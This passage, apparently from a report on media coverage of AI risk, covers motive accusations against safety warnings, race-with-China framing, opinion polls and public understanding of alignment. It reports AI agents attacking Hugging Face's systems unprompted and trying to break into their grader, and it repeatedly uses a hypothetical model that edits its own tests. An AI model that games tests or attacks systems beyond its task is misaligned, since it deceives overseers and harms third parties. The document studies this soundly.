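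Amodei gave two reasons in his essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The first was that AI had been improving much faster since the summer because AI systems now help build their successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had asked the agents to do this, and the targets had nothing to do with their task. They also tried to break into the program grading them. This is reward hacking on a larger scale than Corvane's edited tests. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

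The motive explanations were in print before he published any of this. Ough (2026), in *Welcome to the AI doom wars*, was struck by how fast sceptics had answered Coxon. Some of the explanations concerned money. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argued that a warning of extinction also advertises how powerful the product is. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, called existential risk Anthropic's marketing department. On this view, frightening people also excites investors, which helps a company before it sells shares to the public.

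Others thought the companies wanted regulation that only they could afford. As Ough describes the reasoning, public worry leads to rules, the leading laboratories influence those rules, and experimenting with new models becomes too expensive for potential competitors. This is regulatory capture, in which an industry gets control of the rules meant to restrain it. Amodei expected this accusation, and his essay mentions that people had made it against Anthropic before.

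Researcher Parker Thayer also offered a partisan version, in which the affair was the start of a well-funded campaign to help Democrats regulate AI "into oblivion". He pointed out that two of the biggest donors to groups that warn about AI, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, had invested in Anthropic. Musk replied to Thayer by calling the affair a "psy op", but a few days later Musk agreed with Amodei.

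These stories don't fit together very well. Rules that destroyed the AI industry would be bad for Anthropic's shares, no matter who had invested in it. But a reader who saw the stories on different days might not compare them, and might come away with only the impression that someone had a hidden motive.

### A critic of the coverage

Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, combined several of these explanations to criticize the press. He thinks the doomsday talk helps companies exaggerate what their software can do, makes it easier to pass laws that protect them, distances executives from their own bad decisions, and distracts people from regulators that no longer function. He argues that reporters went along because the story brought clicks and didn't require them to challenge anyone rich.

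This criticism is partly fair. A resignation is not evidence that AI is dangerous, and a newspaper that covers one for days without explaining what the researcher saw has only reported on a young man's bravery. Linehan (2026) complained more mildly in the Irish Times article *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* that the coverage left readers short of answers.

But Bode describes the warning as a claim that software had become sentient. Neither Coxon's resignation message, as Ough quotes it, nor Amodei's essay depends on that claim, because a program can attack the wrong computer without being aware of anything. Bode mentions the recent hacks by AI agents only as the trigger for the panic. He also complains that no journalist asked Coxon whom he had voted for. That would be a good question for a profile, but the answer would not help readers understand why OpenAI's agents targeted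 their own grader.

The claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms is the easiest of the motive explanations to test, at least for its effects. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, described earlier, headlines about catastrophe did not consistently lower concern about bias or lost jobs. An executive might still talk about extinction in the hope of distracting people, even if it doesn't work.

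### The case for sincerity

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, published in October, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) calls all the motive explanations clearly false. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company ties, in which more than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. He also points out that Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about AI and that other researchers gave up valuable shares to speak. Amodei, he adds, was already debating the dangers of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in the technology industry.

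This is strong evidence against the idea that the companies made up the danger to raise money, but they may still benefit from it now. Someone can believe something for thirteen years and then find that it is also good for business, and the belief may shape which remedies they find reasonable. The survey is useful evidence of what researchers expect, but they may have formed their expectations partly by listening to each other.

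Alexander counts Coxon among those who probably gave up millions of dollars by leaving, while Bode says Coxon spoke up only after making a small fortune. Both could be true, but knowing a speaker's finances does little to help readers judge whether he is right.

Johnston (2026) asked who gained from the sceptics' campaign in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, published by the newsletter Model Republic. He collected more than 10,000 Twitter posts and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling safety advocates a cult or attacking METR, a group that evaluates AI models and that Amodei had named as a possible inspector. Each line of attack spiked right after Coxon resigned. Many of the loudest accounts belonged to the White House, to political groups close to the AI industry, or to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of those groups. Johnston concludes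 that the accusation of running a bought campaign applies equally to the accusers and their targets.

He concedes that safety groups are also well funded and deserve scepticism, and that some of the angriest critics had no known ties to the industry. He says less about the fact that he looked for accounts pushing the backlash and asked who ran them, but didn't do the same for accounts spreading the warnings. His results are therefore good evidence that interested parties amplified the backlash, but they don't show that it was more orchestrated than the spread of the warnings.

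Reporters did not have to invent these motives. *Strategic news frames and public policy debates* (Jackson, 2011) found that politicians were active sources of strategy news in British coverage of whether to join the euro. In September 2026 a journalist could fill a story about motives with quotations from a rival company's owner, a campaign group and the president. Readers could also find such claims online without a journalist. *Political cynicism in the digital era*, a meta-analysis of 32 studies, found that exposure to attacks, satire and misleading political content was the most consistent predictor of cynicism.

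### How much an interest proves

Alexander and Johnston were both replying to arguments about motives, so they could hardly avoid discussing motives rather than whether AI systems are dangerous. But a reader who followed the whole exchange would learn a lot about donors and very little about why agents attack graders.

Knowing that a speaker has something to gain should change how much weight we give to what they say. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that Corvane's new model has a serious fault, and then someone announces that it does. The table updates the reader's estimate using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The percentages in the two middle columns are invented.

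| Who gives the warning | Chance of a warning if the fault is real | Chance of a warning if there is no fault | Reader's estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with nothing to gain | 90% | 10% | 69% |
| Someone who gains a little | 90% | 45% | 33% |
| Someone who would warn in any case | 90% | 90% | 20% |

In the bottom row, the speaker's warning is no evidence either way, so the reader stays at the 20 percent she started with. She would have reason to go lower only if she thought Corvane was more likely to announce a fault when there isn't one than when there is. This could be true, since a company with a really dangerous model might prefer to hide it, but it is a separate accusation from hype and needs its own evidence. Much of the commentary in September went from "he would say that anyway" to "so it isn't true", which doesn't follow from the arithmetic.

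The table also covers only the bare announcement. If Corvane publishes the test files its model edited, or outside testers get the same behaviour from the model, the reader can judge the evidence and mostly ignore the company's reasons for releasing it. (Mostly, because a company with an interest may still choose which faults to publish.)

Amodei's essay contains both kinds of claim. Other people can investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and he links to an investigation by METR. His forecast that such a swarm could seize much of the internet within a year rests largely on his own judgement, so his interests matter much more there. They also matter to his choice of example, because his main evidence embarrasses Anthropic's closest rival, although he adds that similar but less severe incidents have happened at Anthropic.

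A good motive story would sort the claims this way, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, comes fairly close. He points out that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares, and he says that Amodei's proposals would all benefit the company. He also believes that Amodei is sincere. He then examines the proposal to give outside evaluators desks inside AI companies, which Amodei compares to bank supervision. Karpf objects that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He predicts that an evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the people at the next desk will eventually apply for a job at the company.

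In Karpf's article, the question of who profits leads to others that readers can check: who pays the evaluators, who can dismiss them, and how many later join the companies they inspected. The article is still about power over AI rather than what goes wrong inside a model, and it would not teach anyone about reward hacking. But it gives readers reasons to doubt a remedy without suggesting that the problem is imaginary.

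People's actions are better evidence of their sincerity than their essays. In September, Karpf observed that Amodei was not worried enough to put off selling shares, and Bode noted that nobody was actually slowing down. Reporters can keep checking both points.

### Worry without trust

No study seems to have measured how much people believe a warning about AI safety after reading news that attributes the warning to its author's motives, though one may exist, as research on AI news is growing fast. The experiment would not be hard to run. Participants would read one of four versions of a story about Corvane's faulty model, with or without an analyst's remark about Corvane's motives, and with or without a description of what the testers found. Around 150 people per version should be enough to detect an effect as large as the average for political news. Testing whether describing the findings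 halves that effect would take about 1,200 per version, or nearly 5,000 in all, about the size of Hoes and Gilardi's largest experiment.

Without a direct test, the best available evidence is from opinion polls, and they suggest that the public hasn't stopped listening to safety warnings. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies and 73 percent were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. At least 47 percent must therefore both distrust those leaders and share a fear that several of them had just expressed.

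Other polls had similar results. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report that 64 percent chose "too fast" in a poll for the Associated Press. Earlier, in the spring, Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) found that Musk's warnings about AI resonated with many respondents, but a majority did not trust him to manage the risk.

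None of this proves that motive stories are harmless. Worry might have been higher without them, and the polls followed weeks when the warnings were also on the front pages. People may also have got their fears from films or from thinking about their own jobs. But the polls do show that distrust of the speaker doesn't always carry over to the warning.

The effect may not carry over to AI news, because cynicism about AI companies can make a reader either more or less worried. A voter who thinks a candidate is lying about his tax plan discounts the plan. But an AI company can announce both a fault and a repair, as Corvane does when it says that its model edited the tests and that retraining has partly fixed this. A cynic can dismiss the first claim as publicity and feel calmer, or dismiss the second as empty reassurance and feel more worried. She can also reason that people who care only about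 money would release a dangerous machine. An experiment that measured only overall worry might average these reactions and find no effect, so researchers would have to ask about the fault and the repair separately.

Citing other people's warnings may in any case be a weak way to persuade people. In the summer of 2026, before Coxon resigned, the message-testing firm Engagious told respondents to worry about catastrophic risks because others had warned of them. According to Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), this first round of messages failed to make a plausible case. The same respondents supported all six policies tested, including mandatory incident reports and a switch to turn off AI in a crisis, whether or not they worried about a catastrophe.

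## Does the race frame change the policies people want?

A reader who believes Corvane's warning still has to decide whether the government should act on it. If Ostrel is a Chinese company, race coverage gives her a reason to say no, because rules that slow Corvane down might give China the lead. Critics fear that many readers are persuaded by this, and that the public ends up wanting faster development and fewer safety tests.

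Race stories could change which policies a reader wants by making her care more about her country's lead, or by convincing her that safety rules would make her country lose it. Most researchers have measured only which policies people support, so they can't distinguish between these two explanations.

### An experiment in which everyone read about the race

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran an early test in June 2018, as part of a survey of what Americans thought about AI. The polling company YouGov supplied a sample of 2,000 adults, and Zhang and Dafoe registered their analysis in advance, according to the full report from GovAI (2019), a research centre on AI policy that began at the University of Oxford. They published the survey in January 2019, and its chapter *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes the experiment.

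Every participant first read that "leading analysts" believed an AI arms race was beginning, with the United States and China spending billions on AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations and propaganda. About a quarter, the control group, then went straight to the questions. The rest read one of three short news articles before answering. One quoted a senior National Security Council official and argued that America should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. Another quoted Elon Musk and warned that the arms race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

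Participants then rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

On average, people weakly agreed with both. Only the Musk article changed their answers, and it lowered agreement with military investment. GovAI reports a 27 percent drop but doesn't explain what the percentage is of, so the direction of the change is more useful than its size.

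Even the direction of the effect is a little uncertain. Zhang and Dafoe tested how three articles affected responses to two statements, which makes six comparisons. If none of the articles had any effect, there would still be about a 26 percent chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5 percent level. The Hawking article made nearly the same argument as the Musk article and had no significant effect. Zhang and Dafoe also write that readers of the Musk article were more likely to see the two policies as mutually exclusive. But the correlation between the two answers was −0.12 in that group and −0.06 in the control group, according to the appendix GovAI published with the survey. With about 500 people in each group, chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

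The experiment can't measure the effect of the race frame because the control group also read about the arms race. It shows only what an article adds once people already believe there is a race. The article urging Americans to stay ahead may have changed nothing because the opening prompt had already persuaded people. Zhang and Dafoe would have needed a group that never saw the prompt to test this, but their design was reasonable for studying how to communicate the dangers of an arms race, which was their aim.

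### Good news and bad news about AI

In May 2024, researchers surveyed 3,165 Americans and gave some of them a mock news article about AI. One version (426 words) described how AI would improve health care, work, public safety and education. Another (405 words) described what could go wrong in the same areas. A control group read only a definition of AI. Respondents then answered questions on scales from 1 to 7. The table shows how far each article moved the average answer.

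| Article | Support for developing AI | Importance of federal regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | +0.24 | No significant change |
| Risks | −0.67 | +0.21 |

The published p-values imply a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. The risks article therefore lowered support for developing AI by about d = 0.38 but raised support for regulation by only about d = 0.12, perhaps because many people already wanted regulation.

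The comparison with the control group is imperfect because the researchers dropped anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, which removed impatient people from the article groups but not from the control group. This is probably why the control group had 1,330 people and the article groups had 829 and 877.

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) found that good news about AI had a different effect. In their sample of 2,142 Americans, support for regulation fell among those told about AI's benefits for the environment. Perhaps good news weakens support for rules mainly when it addresses the concern behind them.

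Race coverage contains both kinds of news. "Ostrel's new model beats Corvane's" reports an achievement and "China is catching up" reports a threat, but neither describes what could go wrong inside the model. The benefits article is probably the closer match to the Ostrel headline, and it did not change support for regulation. But neither experiment tested stories that mention a rival.

### Adding a rival to the question

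Pollsters have tested this more often than experimenters. Brookings (2018) asked 2,000 American internet users whether AI technologies should be developed for warfare, and 30 percent said yes. When it asked the same people to suppose that adversaries were already developing them, 45 percent said yes, and opposition fell from 39 percent to 25 percent. Gallup found in 2025 that 48 percent of Americans opposed developing autonomous weapons that use AI, and it also described support for them as conditional.

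America's New Majority Project (2024), a Republican-aligned group, came closer to the subject of safety rules. In May 2024 the group asked 2,000 registered voters whether they preferred policies that let Americans develop AI "as quickly as possible" or policies that limit its development. It then raised the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI and asked again. Support for speed rose from 19 to 33 percent, and support for limits fell from 66 to 50 percent.

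That is a large shift for a few sentences about China, but the poll had no control group. People who hear the same question twice may think the pollster expects a different answer. The summary of results from America's New Majority Project also doesn't mention giving respondents any argument for limits between the two times they were asked. The group does note that rapid development remained a minority position.

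University of Maryland researchers showed Americans arguments for and against a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. Between 60 and 64 percent found the arguments against it convincing, including the argument that restraint could give enemies the upper hand. Between 74 and 81 percent found the arguments in favour convincing, and 74 percent supported the treaty. So the argument from rivalry can convince most people without determining which policy they support. Newspaper readers may see only that argument, because a reporter writing about who is ahead has no particular reason to include the other side.

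A few recent experiments vary whether people are reminded of the rivalry. Lee, Larsen and Wu (2025), in *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China*, reminded randomly chosen Chinese internet users of the AI competition with the United States or of American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. The reminders made people more willing to share their personal data with private companies, especially men and people with a college education. They also strengthened the belief that Chinese companies need data to compete in AI. Lee and colleagues think nationalism explains the effect.

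This finding comes closest to what critics of race coverage fear, because people gave up some protection for the sake of a national contest. But the protection was their own privacy, which each person could decide about individually, and Chinese readers may respond differently from Americans or Europeans. The paper doesn't cover support for safety rules.

Rivalry can also make people want more restrictions. In a preregistered survey experiment reported in *One Schema, Two Verdicts?*, Cheng (2026) found that signals of a technological threat from abroad made people feel less favorable towards a foreign AI system. In a pilot for Zhang and Zu's *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, 199 Americans rated whether the government should restrict or encourage a technology such as ChatGPT or DeepSeek. On average, they gave 3.5 to an advanced American technology and 2.6 to one from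 a competing country, with higher numbers meaning more encouragement. The sample is too small for the exact figures to matter much, but the gap suggests that someone who reads about a race may want tougher rules for Ostrel and looser ones for Corvane. A survey that covers only whether "AI" needs more regulation could miss both changes.

None of these researchers tested whether adding the race frame to a news story changes people's support for safety rules on their own country's companies. Hoes and Gilardi varied the danger described in their AI headlines, but not whether the headlines mentioned a race. A new experiment would need roughly 1,100 people per version to have a good chance of detecting an effect on support for regulation about as large as the risks article's.

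### How both sides can claim a majority

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 adults. Forty-three percent said it is extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, 34 percent said it is somewhat important, and 22 percent said it is not too or not at all important. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose the top two answers (54 percent to 34 percent), and people over 65 were more than twice as likely to do so as people under 30.

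The research institute RAND asked a similar question in spring 2025. In *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72 percent of 2,000 adults rated American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10. RAND asked whether the public shares the White House's view that AI is a contest the country must win, and answered with "a resounding yes".

But Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, also report that 78 percent of the same respondents gave 6 or more to the importance of monitoring the most capable AI systems for safety and having a responsible body oversee them. At least half of the sample must therefore have rated both leadership and oversight that highly. Respondents did not have to choose between the two, so these ratings don't show which they would put first.

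In an April survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research, a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if that meant potentially ceding the lead in AI to China (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). More Republicans chose the rules than opposed them. The firm had found much the same in March 2025, when a majority of voters also wanted America to keep its lead and slow China's progress. Its February 2026 survey did not pose this trade-off, but it suggests why voters lean towards rules. Seventy percent expected AI to change their lives within five years, and more of these people expected the change to be negative (43 percent) than positive (25 percent).

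| Poll | What people were weighing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | Importance of leading | 43% extremely or very, 34% somewhat |
| RAND, spring 2025 | Importance of leading | 72% gave 6 or more out of 10 |
| Sargent and colleagues, same people | Importance of safety monitoring | 78% gave 6 or more out of 10 |
| Swartz, April 2026 | Stricter rules against possibly losing the lead | Majority for stricter rules |
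| America's New Majority Project, May 2024 | Limits against speed, before and after hearing about China | Limits 66%, then 50% |

Politicians could accurately cite public opinion to argue for either loosening the rules (the first two rows) or tightening them (the next two).

The wording of a trade-off matters because it sets a price. Suppose a voter values safety rules at S and her country's lead at L, and thinks there is a probability p that the rules would cost it the lead. She should prefer the rules if

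S > p × L

If a survey respondent values AI rules at 4 and a lead over China at 10, she supports the rules as long as she thinks the chance that they would end the lead is below 40 percent. When she is told that the rules could "potentially" end the lead, she can assume the chance is 10 percent and support them. When she is told that China will win if the rules pass, the chance becomes 100 percent and she opposes them, even though her values haven't changed.

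Race coverage could work the same way. If stories repeatedly quote executives who say that regulation will let China win, readers' estimate of p may rise even if they care no more about the lead than before. An experiment on the race frame should therefore ask people how likely they think a rule is to make their country lose the lead (p) and how much they would mind losing it (L). An article on what the rules require could correct a mistaken estimate of p, but probably wouldn't change L much.

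The wording of the trade-off question also implies that the United States has a lead to cede to China, but in Pew's survey only 12 percent of Americans thought the United States was ahead. Thirty-six percent thought China was, and 33 percent weren't sure. People who think China already leads see no lead to give up, so they may choose the rules more readily than they would if they thought the United States was ahead. This also suggests that if race coverage is as common as critics say, it hasn't taught the public who is ahead.

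A poll's sponsor also matters, because sponsors who want rules tend to publish polls that favour rules. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026), written for Semafor, describes a poll commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of artists and creative organisations whose members' jobs AI threatens. In 2024 the AI Policy Institute shared with TIME a poll in which three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a careful approach to racing China. The result from America's New Majority Project is stronger evidence, because its sponsor was worried about limits on AI, and limits still came out ahead by 17 points after voters had heard about China.

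If race coverage leaves readers knowing less about AI, it could also weaken support for regulation, even when it never mentions rules. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of seven countries in which people who knew more about AI supported regulation more, as did people who saw AI as a high risk. But this is a correlation, and support for regulation was high in the United States anyway.

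### China as an argument against rules

American policy has not followed these polls very closely. One explanation, given in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* from the AI policy newsletter Transformer, is that technology companies have used the race with China to get what they want from the government. In 2018, after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting American work on technologies like facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that claimed SB 1047, a Californian bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's comments on the Trump administration's AI plan mention China more than thirty times and invoke it for every proposal, including looser copyright rules for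 training data.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He says this belief assumes that a lead in AI lasts, that regulation slows innovation, and that being ahead without safeguards makes a country safer. He disputes all three assumptions. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, so a country would be giving up permanent safeguards for a temporary lead. Clear rules can attract investment by reducing uncertainty. A country that races without safeguards may be the first to deploy a system it cannot control.

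The second of these is harder to defend in general. Much of the research he cites on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules, and China's experience with AI points the other way. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, Chinese rules that took effect in 2023 require companies to register their models and test them extensively before release. Some companies waited several months for approval, and others gave up on generative AI for industrial applications. But many of the tests check whether a model gives acceptable answers on sensitive political subjects, so the delays don't show how much it would slow companies down to test whether a model edits its own tests.

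People can also draw the opposite conclusion from a shrinking gap. If China is two percent behind, an American official may think every month counts. Abiri's argument is strongest if AI systems spread quickly and no country keeps an important advantage for long. Someone who expects the leading country to gain a permanent advantage, because its AI soon becomes much better at building AI, will value even a two-month lead. That person may also be very worried about losing control of the system, as Amodei is, so accepting the race doesn't by itself determine how much regulation someone wants.

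People use the race story to argue for more regulation as well as less. Amodei has used it to argue for tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China, and the Biden administration introduced such controls in October 2022. Nvidia, which makes the chips, argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Companies have also cited the race to ask for larger defence budgets and more data centres. A newspaper that treats AI as a race therefore gives readers a goal that can be used to justify very different policies.

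Transformer's author concedes that some people who tell the story have legitimate concerns, and the newsletter discloses that its main funder also backed policy groups that shaped the Biden controls. An earlier essay, *Regulate or Compete?*, takes the concern seriously but concludes that the risks of AI justify safeguards even if they stifle some innovation. It also notes that critics of privacy rules and of breaking up large technology companies had used the same argument about China. On that view, a reporter should not dismiss the trade-off as an invention of lobbyists, but should ask how much a particular rule would slow anyone down before repeating it.

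### Did the news carry the idea?

Polls show that voters want more rules on AI, not fewer. If race coverage has led to looser policy, it would have had to do so by influencing officials more directly, or by making AI matter less to voters when they choose whom to elect.

Most of the events in Transformer's history didn't depend on news reporting. Executives testified to Congress, wrote to the White House, briefed intelligence officials and paid for campaigns. Some of the newspaper and magazine items were paid placements. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told President Trump in a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post that "America Must Win the AI War". A defence contractor and a think tank made a similar argument in a sponsored article in The Atlantic. Services that distribute press releases also supplied nearly a third of the race language that Imbrie and colleagues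 counted in American news.

The order of events can also be evidence that news coverage didn't cause a policy. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on the day he took office in January 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day, and Trump's adviser David Sacks then said that R1 showed Trump had been right to revoke the order. The excited coverage of DeepSeek came after the decision, so it can't have caused it, though it may have made that decision easier to defend and the next one easier to make.

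News could still matter in less visible ways. Officials who read the same argument in the newspaper every morning may come to see it as common sense. A lobbyist who mentions China to a senator has less explaining to do if the senator has read about the race for years. Officials may also misjudge what voters want if they see only polls on how important it is to lead in AI.

Researchers could start by recording when the claim about China first appeared in company letters, news reports and legislators' speeches during the fight over SB 1047. If legislators repeated phrases from the letters before any newspaper had printed them, lobbying more likely spread the claim. If legislators picked up the phrases only after a burst of coverage, news may have helped, although a company can plan its letters and interviews for the same week.

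A better comparison would be between legislators who heard from the same lobbyists but whose local newspapers covered AI differently. Researchers would have to account for party, campaign donations and the number of technology companies in each district. They would also need to track advice from think tanks, because a legislator might get the idea from a think tank's report without reading a race story.

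Researchers could also run experiments on officials. A draft paper by Furnas, Jia and colleagues (2026) reports randomised experiments in which geopolitical considerations affected how American policymakers and scientists judged proposals for research with China. A similar study could give legislative staff a short article about Corvane's faulty model, with or without Ostrel's lead, and give half of each group a letter from an industry association warning about China. Staff would then say whether they would recommend a bill requiring outside tests. If mentioning Ostrel's lead reduced support only among staff who had also read the letter, news coverage would be making lobbying more effective. If the letter had the same effect with either article, lobbying would be just as effective without the race frame.

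## What else could explain poor public understanding of alignment?

Critics of race coverage assume that the public understands alignment poorly. They are probably right, but nobody seems to have measured it. Few surveys, if any, seem to ask why an AI system might score well without doing what its makers want. Pollsters have measured how worried people are, how much they think they know, and whether they can recognise a few facts about chatbots. None of these measures understanding of alignment, though the last comes closest.

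### What the surveys measure

Many voters worry about AI, but they could do so without knowing anything about how a model learns. According to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 84 percent of likely voters agreed in June that losing control of AI is a serious risk and that Congress should address it. Eighty-six percent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, although the question didn't specify whether the switch would act on the chips, the model or the power supply.

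Self-ratings are not much better. When Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked Americans in March how much they felt they knew about AI, 45 percent said a great deal or a good amount, against 47 percent a year earlier. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found at about the same time that 78 percent had heard, read or seen at least a moderate amount about it. But another year of hearing about AI had not made people feel better informed. Self-ratings are also a poor guide to what people know. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (2026) describes a study that gave teachers both a self-rating questionnaire and a 25-question test, and the results did not match.

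A few pollsters have asked questions about AI that have right and wrong answers. Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, reanalysed a survey of 2,301 American adults that the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research ran in August 2025. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*, asked 2,519 adults in October 2025 about AI "hallucinations", the false statements that chatbots sometimes make up. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey that asked 2,000 adults which of 16 things AI could already do. In April 2026, YouGov tested whether people could identify the abbreviation LLM, which stands for large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

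| What respondents had to know | Survey | Share who got it right |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots write and answer questions with text | Mishra | 86% |
| AI can give a wrong answer to a factual question | Eom and colleagues | 66% |
| What it means for AI to hallucinate | Mishra | 51% |
| Whether AI can deceive people | Bryson Gillette | Just under half |
| Whether AI can act to prevent its own shutdown | Bryson Gillette | Fewer still |
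| AI learned to write by reading huge amounts of text | Mishra | 39% |
| What "LLM" stands for | YouGov | 34% |
| A chatbot answers by guessing the next words from patterns | Mishra | 28% |

The wrong answers are more informative than the scores. A third of the people in Mishra's data thought that programmers had written rules for how an LLM should write. That mistake hinders understanding of alignment much more than not knowing what LLM stands for. Someone who believes it would conclude that a model that edits its tests must contain a bad rule, which somebody can find and delete. They would take the news that retraining only partly helped Corvane's model as a sign of incompetence.

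The answer key is open to some dispute, though. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) lists both alignment and next-token prediction, the technical name for guessing the next word, among six subjects that people commonly misunderstand. Lin explains the errors but doesn't count how many people make them.

Some statements in the survey by Eom and colleagues bear more closely on why AI misbehaves. Just 49 percent of respondents rejected the idea that AI makes things up only when somebody uses it in a bad way, and 51 percent rejected the idea that a well-written prompt always gets the truth. By comparison, 70 percent of respondents in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. More people seem to know that AI makes mistakes than know that it can do so without a careless or malicious user.

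Forty-two percent also agreed, at least somewhat, that generative AI systems can do only what humans tell them to do, and 33 percent disagreed. Some of those who agreed may have meant only that a chatbot waits for a prompt. But anyone who meant it literally will struggle to understand how OpenAI's agents could attack Hugging Face when nobody had told them to.

The two Bryson Gillette items on deception and shutdown concern findings from alignment research, but a person who suspects AI of everything would get both right. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, which published the survey and campaigns on AI risk, reports that people who know more about AI demand tighter safeguards. Part of that link may arise because suspicious people score higher on the quiz, although the quiz also listed things AI could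 not do, such as feel genuine emotions, and a suspicious person might get those wrong.

All this makes it likely that few people understand alignment, since someone who thinks programmers wrote an AI's rules would have to unlearn that first. It doesn't show how few, and nobody can say whether the number rose or fell as race coverage grew, or whether readers of race-heavy newspapers know less than other readers. The critics claim that people would know more if the coverage were different. That could be true even if understanding never fell, since hardly anyone outside the field had heard of alignment ten years ago. But the polls above would look the same if something else were keeping people from learning about alignment.

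One more survey question could help show whether people understand the alignment problem, even if they have never met the word "alignment". Respondents would read that a company's model edited its tests, and that the company retrained it until it stopped doing so on those tests. They would then say what the company can now conclude. Respondents have understood the problem if they answer that the model has stopped on the tests used in the retraining, and missed it if they answer that the model has stopped editing tests altogether.

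### A hard subject and divided experts

Alignment may simply be too hard for most people to learn from the news, however reporters tell it. A survey of specialists counts against the strongest form of this explanation. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 replied. A third of them had either never heard of the alignment problem or only heard of it. These people could certainly have followed an explanation, so difficulty was not what stopped them. It is also hard to blame newspapers, since researchers learn about their own field from papers and colleagues. Most likely their work had never required them to know about it. (People who answer an email about AI safety are probably more familiar with it than those who delete the email, so the share among all specialists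 at the time may have been higher.)

Ordinary intuition is a more plausible obstacle for everyone else. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) had people make economic choices, for example about risk, and then predict what generative AI would choose on a user's behalf. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what the AI chose, and individuals tended to predict that the AI would choose as they had. Alignment involves more than matching people's economic choices, but someone who assumes that a machine will choose much as they would has little reason to wonder whether its training worked.

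People also don't readily think of AI as something that misbehaves. In interviews about chatbots and similar systems for *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), a third of participants mentioned no bad behaviour by the AI until the interviewer asked about it directly. Their examples then included biased output, untrustworthy information and making people lazy. These concerns are related to alignment but don't lead directly to an understanding of it.

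The lack of intuition and the lack of need are alternative explanations that do not depend on strategy framing. They would keep knowledge low even if every newspaper stopped covering AI as a race.

Unlike the other explanations, disagreement among experts can produce strategy framing as well as poor understanding. Field's respondents fell into two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Thirty-five percent agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it is unclear whether existing research on misalignment will suffice as systems become more capable. Trexler observes that conflict frames appeal to journalists' norms of balance, because journalists can set out both sides and appear neutral. A reporter who can't judge which camp is right can still describe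 who belongs to each, who pays them and which has influence with the president.

Disagreement among experts explains less of the public's poor understanding than it seems to. Experts mostly disagree about what today's failures mean for future models, and a reporter can explain how Corvane's model came to edit its tests without settling whether later models will be dangerous.

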